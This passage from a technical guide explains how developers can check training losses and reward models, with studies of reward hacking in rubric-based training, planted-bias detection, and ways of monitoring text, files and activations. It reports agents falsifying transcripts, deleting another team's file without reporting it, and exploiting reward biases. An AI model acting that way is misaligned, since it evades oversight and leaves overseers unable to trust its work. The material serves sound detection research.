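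Seventeen people then compared grids of nine images from the same category and cast 2,929 valid votes on which grid looked more realistic. They preferred the trained generators to the originals in all three model families. They also preferred real validation photographs to the best generator, which had an FID of 0.77 and an average ratio of 1.89. The average ratio ranks the photographs and that generator in the same order as the voters did, but FID scores the generator better than the photographs.

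All the trained generators in this study had trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, so the votes do not show whether people prefer a generator trained on SigLIP alone to one trained on Inception alone. Yang and colleagues report that the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures, but they judged the pictures themselves.

They also warn that the average depends on the choice of networks and cannot replace human evaluation, and that all six probably miss some visible faults. All six ratios miss any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged, because the Fréchet distance uses only those. For example, a feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the distance between them is zero. A generator that copied its training photographs would also score perfectly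 in every space. To catch copying, a developer would have to compare individual outputs with the training set.

### Text, system state and internal activations

A check on a language model can examine what the model wrote, what it changed, or its internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute.

Reading the text takes the least effort of these and works for almost any task. A person or another model can look for wrong facts in an answer, or for signs of cheating in the written reasoning. But if the training score also came from a model that read the text, this check uses the same input and may have many of the same blind directions. It also depends on the record being accurate and complete. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that after OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR found successful small falsifications in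 roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's interpretability team expects models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

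A check on system state compares files, databases and settings before and after a task, so it does not rely on the agent's description of its work. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file left no report, but comparing inventories of the storage from before and after the task would have revealed the missing file. A developer can check code in the same way by running the finished program on new inputs in a clean copy of the system.

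The comparison covers only the places someone thought to record. It also misses actions that leave no lasting change, such as reading private data and sending it elsewhere, or altering a grading program and then restoring it. Logs of commands and network traffic can reveal some of these actions if the agent has no access to the logs. For an essay or a piece of advice, the text is the whole product, so a state check adds nothing.

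Activations can contain information that appears in neither the text nor the files. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the J-lens, a tool that lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original averages over many positions in a text, some of which contribute mostly noise. The new version gives little weight to groups of activations that produce poor readings and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

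Such tools are themselves representations, and they can miss a concept or report one that played no part in the answer. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Because these monitors can be wrong, they are best used to flag cases for closer inspection. When an agent changes files or systems, checking their state gives firmer evidence of what happened, and text and activations can help explain why.

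### Checks for common losses

The table lists a suggested starting point for each of the main losses. Any check is worth testing on known errors first, because finding no errors gives little reassurance if the check has never detected a planted one.

| Loss or training score | Errors it can miss or underweight | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | Blur and lost texture | Power at each frequency; a perceptual distance |
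| SSIM | Small false structures; changes in brightness | Expert comparison of the important regions; pixel error |
| Perceptual loss | Colours and patterns that its layer barely registers | Pixel error; features of a network with different training data |
| Adversarial loss | Realistic but wrong content | Comparison with the target, such as whether a face still matches |
| Squared error on latents | Details that the encoder discards | Comparison of decoded images with originals, especially small print and faces |
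| Fréchet distance in one feature space | Faults outside those features; copied training images | Ratios in unused feature spaces; human comparison; search for near-copies |
| Spectrogram magnitudes | Timing differences between channels | Measured delay between channels; listening tests |
| Squared error on weather maps | Weak storms and missing fine detail | Energy at each scale; peak wind speeds |
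| Cross-entropy | Rare but serious errors in names and digits | Exact comparison of facts; success on complete tasks |
| Distance between text embeddings | Changed facts and negations | Questions about specific facts; exact comparison of names and numbers |
| Reward model | Persuasive errors; excess length or confidence | Blind human comparison; edited answers; search for disagreement |
| Unit tests | Untested inputs, insecure code and side effects | New tests that the model has not seen; security review; comparison of files before and after |

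## Running the check during training and deciding whether to train on it

A check protects a training run only if someone runs it regularly and has decided beforehand which result should interrupt the training. A developer who sees the scores first and picks a threshold afterwards can explain away almost any decline. The routine is:

1. Before training, fix the check, the inputs to test, the interval between tests and the change that will count as an alarm.
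2. Record a baseline by scoring the starting model's outputs with both the training score and the check.
3. At each interval, have the current model respond to the same inputs with the same settings, and score those outputs both ways.
4. Subtract the check from the training score, and compare this gap with the baseline.
5. If the gap has risen past the threshold, pause training and investigate.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a reward model's score to train a language model to answer questions about household appliances. The check is a program that compares every number and part name in an answer with the appliance's manual and reports the share that match. The team tests the model on the same 400 questions every 500 training steps. To put the reward score and the check's score on the same scale, the team subtracts each score's baseline average and divides by its baseline standard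 deviation.

| Step | Training score | Check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 1,500 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The gap clearly widens at step 1,500, before the check starts to fall. A wider gap is worth investigating, but it does not prove harm, since random error in the training score can also cause it. A clear fall in the check is a reason to stop training.

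### Choosing the threshold and the sample size

If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, its average over 400 answers has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. The rise of 0.20 at step 1,500 is four standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. With 100 answers, the standard error would be 0.10 and the same rise would be only two standard errors, which is much less convincing.

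This calculation treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline is also estimated from 400 answers, but to different questions, the standard error of the change is 0.07. Reusing the questions cancels part of the error, because a question that produces a large gap at one step tends to do so at the next. If the correlation between the two gaps is 0.5, the standard error of the change is 0.05 again.

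Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. The next table is for a standard error of 0.05 and 20 independent tests during a run. The last column gives the chance that a single test detects a true rise of 0.2.

| Threshold | False alarm in one test | At least one in 20 tests | True rise of 0.2 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 37% | 98% |
| 0.15 | 0.13% | 3% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | 0.06% | 50% |
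| 0.10, confirmed on 400 new questions | 0.05% | 1% | 95% |

A threshold equal to the smallest rise that matters misses that rise half the time. The rule in the last row is a better compromise. After a first alarm, the starting model and the current model both answer 400 new questions, and the alarm counts only if the gap between the scores has again risen by at least 0.10. The appliance team uses this rule and measures a rise of 0.18 on the new questions.

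A sample of 400 is too small to detect rare errors reliably. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous instruction, the sample has only a 33% chance of including one. The standard error also accounts only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs, and a second run with a different random seed could diverge earlier or later.

### A panel of judges that shared the rubric

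*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind on models that answer medical and science questions. During training, a language model called the verifier decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in training, also graded answers to 300 fixed test questions in each subject.

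When the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the score from the panel of three judges levelled off. During training, the judges unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier had credited since the previous test. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

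Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, supported the panel's. With the weak verifier, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early.

But the panel used the same rubrics as the verifier, so using stronger judges did not reveal faults that the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

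Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. The difference had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the stopping point it indicated was within 100 steps of the panel's. Because the signal measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, it probably misses the same faults as the rubric.

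### Planting a bias to find out when exploitation starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm came early or late. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with CHERRL, a test environment in which they plant the bias themselves. One language model grades each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy trains on the sum, and the first grade alone serves as the clean reward. In a sample from 24 training steps, the clean reward differed from human grades by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

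The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each of the four biases on two data sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

The researchers used two measures to identify the onset. The reward gap is the average difference between the training score and the clean reward. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means one answer in five received it. Shortcut prevalence is the share of answers with a training score of at least 0.99 that contain the planted feature, which the researchers detected with fixed text patterns. They smoothed both measures over five steps and took the onset to be the first step at which both passed their thresholds.

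Because any single pair of thresholds would have been arbitrary, they combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They used the most common result among the 12 pairs as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range. The width of the range varied from 4 steps in one run to 142 in another, in which the format spread gradually.

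Wang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the onset from the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, without the clean reward. Their detector, RHDA, is an agent that compares answers from different steps, runs calculations and narrows down the period in which a suspicious feature spreads. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor. The monitor judged each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three answers from that step and the model's reasoning for them, but not the training score.

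| Data set and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |
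| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

Over the six runs, RHDA's errors added up to 120 steps, 82 of them from the gradual format run. Claude Code's total was between 198 and 420, depending on the language model it used. The total of 198 came from the same Qwen model that RHDA used, so RHDA's search procedure probably accounts for much of its advantage. RHDA cost about five cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

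The simple monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, as did a second version with access to the training score. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and is suspicious only when it becomes far more common.

These results do not include a false-alarm rate because the researchers scored the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation. Raising an alarm on every run would not have lowered a detector's score. Detectors could also find the right step but misdiagnose the problem, as when a version of RHDA that used a different model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench within one step but described it as a format template.

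Exploitation started early when the planted feature already tended to occur in good answers, and late when it tended to occur in bad ones, as self-praise did. Two of the shortcuts had spread before step 100, so a check has to run often from the start of training.

Whether a developer notices the harm from a biased reward also depends on the check. After training with the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who used only that check would have recorded an improvement.

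### What to do after an alarm

Before attributing a wider gap to the loss, a developer should rule out a mistake in the measurement or the code. A new version of a judge or a change in sampling settings can widen the gap by itself. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in one line of TRL, a widely used training library, that corrupted the gradients while the training loss fell normally. A contributor found it by comparing the code with the method's published specification.

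If the alarm recurs on new inputs, the next step is to read the outputs on which the training score and the check disagree most. After finding a suspicious feature, the developer can count how often it occurs in saved copies of the model, first at wide intervals and then more closely where the count rises. Comparing only the first and last copies is misleading. In an exploratory run, an agent that Wang and colleagues tested compared only those two and placed the onset at step 631, but the reference onset was step 116.

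A few blind human comparisons can then show whether the training score or the check is closer to the real goal. The check may be wrong. In the invented case, it would reject a correct conversion from inches to centimetres because the converted number is not in the manual. The fix would be to correct the program and score the baseline again.

Suppose instead that the appliance team finds answers padded with specifications from other products. The padding appears in 2% of answers at step 1,000 and 15% at step 1,500, and people prefer the answers without it. The team returns to the copy of the model saved at step 1,000 and adds examples of padded answers, marked as worse, to the reward model's training data.

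Choosing the earlier copy uses the check to select a model, so the check is no longer strictly held out. One such decision makes the check only slightly less independent, but after many restarts the team would need another measure for the final evaluation.

### Retraining the feature space along with the generator

The image generators in the previous section that trained on Fréchet distances matched real photographs in fixed feature spaces. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, searched for a weakness in this approach. They froze a generator and trained one noise pattern for all images to minimize FID. The noise visibly spoiled the images, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Real validation photographs score 1.68, so the noise closed almost half the gap in FID between the generated images and real ones.

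Ordinary training can produce a similar result. When the small pixel generator JiT-B was trained on Inception features, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, but its CLIP ratio, which training did not use, got worse by 8.5%. A developer who tracked only the Inception ratio would have concluded that the model was improving.

Their remedy, AdvFD, keeps three fixed feature networks (SigLIP, Inception and MAE) and adds a trainable copy of Inception. Training alternates between two updates:

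1. With all the feature networks frozen, the generator changes to reduce its Fréchet distance from real images in every feature space, including the trainable one.
2. With the generator frozen, the trainable network changes its features to increase the distance between real and generated images.

If the generator leaves some visible difference uncorrected, the second update can make that difference large in the trainable space, which gives the generator a gradient to reduce it. The procedure resembles a GAN, except that the network gives each image a list of features instead of a discriminator's single score. The usual Fréchet formula then compares the features' means and covariances.

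The trainable network could also increase the distance without finding any new difference. Multiplying all its features by 10 multiplies the Fréchet distance by 100. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues whiten the features, which means rescaling them by the statistics of the real images:

$$\bar\psi(x)=\big(\psi(x)-\mu\big)\,(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

Here ψ(x) is the list of features for image x, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The whitened features of real images have mean 0 and variance close to 1 in nearly every direction, so enlarging all the features has almost no effect. Without whitening, training became unstable and JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69, compared with 1.00 for the original method with fixed spaces.

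The table gives the average ratio in three feature spaces that training did not use: ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. Lower is better, and real validation images score 1.

| Generator | Fixed spaces only | With the retrained space | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 8.45 | 6.03 | 29% |
| JiT-L | 5.46 | 3.20 | 41% |
| JiT-H | 4.44 | 2.93 | 34% |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 2.57 | 6% |
| pMF-H | 2.69 | 2.50 | 7% |

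The gains are large for the three JiT models and small for the pMF models, which are one-step generators that were already closer to real images. FID would have shown little of this, since it improved only from 0.77 to 0.73 for JiT-L.

Two comparisons on JiT-B suggest that the retraining itself matters. When the researchers added the extra copy of Inception but kept it frozen, the average in the unused spaces was 8.71, slightly worse than without it. Training with the original loss for the same computing time as AdvFD gave 8.63. Inception was already one of the three fixed networks, so the frozen copy mostly gave it more weight, and the result does not show that adding a different frozen network would fail.

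The settings also affect the results. Starting the trainable network from SigLIP or MAE instead of Inception gave averages of about 7.4, and doubling the weight of the adaptive term gave 6.74. The researchers chose the best settings using the same unused spaces, so those spaces may not have been fully held out. Choosing among a few settings could hardly explain improvements of 30% to 40%. Human ratings would be a stronger test, but the paper relies on example images instead. It covers only 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images.

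### The case for and against training on a check

If a check finds errors that the loss misses, the most direct way to correct them is to add the check to the loss. Doing so can also improve results on measures that aren't in the loss. In the earlier comparison of feature spaces, for example, adding SigLIP and MAE to an Inception loss brought images much closer to real ones in CLIP features.

A check that becomes part of the loss no longer provides independent evidence of whether the answers have improved. Suppose the appliance team adds the manual lookup to the reward. The lookup score will probably rise, perhaps because the model gives more correct figures or because it gives fewer figures. If an answer without numbers or part names gets full marks, "Tighten the screw firmly" scores better than an instruction with a slightly wrong torque.

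*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) reports a very similar effect. When a model was trained to write summaries that agree with their source, its summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This happened with each of five scoring models alone and with an ensemble of all five.

### What a fixed ensemble can correct

An ensemble combines scores from several models, for example by averaging them, so an output that exploits a fault in one model gains less if the others lack that fault. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into several reward models. They built some ensembles from reward models based on different copies and others from reward models based on the same copy.

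Each kind of scorer selected the best of several candidate summaries of online posts. A larger reward model rated the selected summary above an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases when the scorer was a single reward model, 87.3% when it was an ensemble built from one copy of T5, and 90% when it was an ensemble built from five. Differences between ensemble members that arose early in training were therefore more useful than differences introduced only in the last stage.

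Even the more varied ensembles of reward models had faults that all their members shared. Training a chat assistant against one of these ensembles raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the human comparison data to about 50%. When a summarization model was trained for general quality, its summaries doubled in length. The members had all learned from the same comparisons, and they tended to make the same mistakes on answers unlike any in those data.

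The evaluator also affected how much exploitation the researchers found. The larger reward model, which had trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, showed a smaller decline in quality than PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on them. A check should therefore use an evaluator trained on different data where possible.

The effect of shared errors follows from a standard formula, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to reward models. If J models have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

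$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.4, averaging five models leaves 52% of a single model's error variance, and averaging nine leaves 47%. Adding more models can't reduce the variance below 40%.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if they had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of the items were ambiguous to people too, so the correlation may differ on clearer tasks.

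Comparing the scores of reward models in an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as a verified answer or a human judgment. But if the developer has only one outside measure, its random errors look exactly like an error that all the reward models share.

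They also tested ensembles of reward models on school maths problems, using them to choose the best of 32 solutions from a small language model. An ensemble of five overestimated the quality of the chosen solution less than single reward models did, and picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often. None of five alternatives to a plain average, including more elaborate weightings, picked correct solutions clearly more often. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed modest differences.

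### Adaptive checks and a permanent held-out check

An ensemble's shared errors stay fixed, so a model trained against it can eventually learn to exploit them. An adaptive check, such as AdvFD's retrained feature space, changes with the generator, which makes any one weakness harder to exploit for long. For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults or updating the rubric during training, but they tested neither.

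However, an adaptive check measures progress poorly because its features change during training. If its distance falls from 5 to 4, the images may have improved, or the features may have become less sensitive to errors. Gao and colleagues could measure their improvement only because they also had fixed feature spaces that they kept out of training. Adaptation also takes extra computing time and can make training unstable.

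Checks on reasoning carry a similar risk: training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can make the monitor less informative.

Training on a check is usually worthwhile if the error is well understood and another good check exists. If a developer has only one trustworthy check, it is safer to keep that check out of the loss and correct the error through better training data or a different loss term.

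The appliance team could add the manual lookup to the reward, then write a new check that tests whether each answer includes the figures the customer needs. That check would catch a model that avoids mistakes by leaving numbers out. The team would record a new baseline before resuming training, then use the new check to trigger alarms. They would use blind comparisons by people who have repaired the appliances only in the final evaluation, not to train or select models. If those comparisons led to another round of training, the team would need new questions, and preferably new judges, for the next final test.
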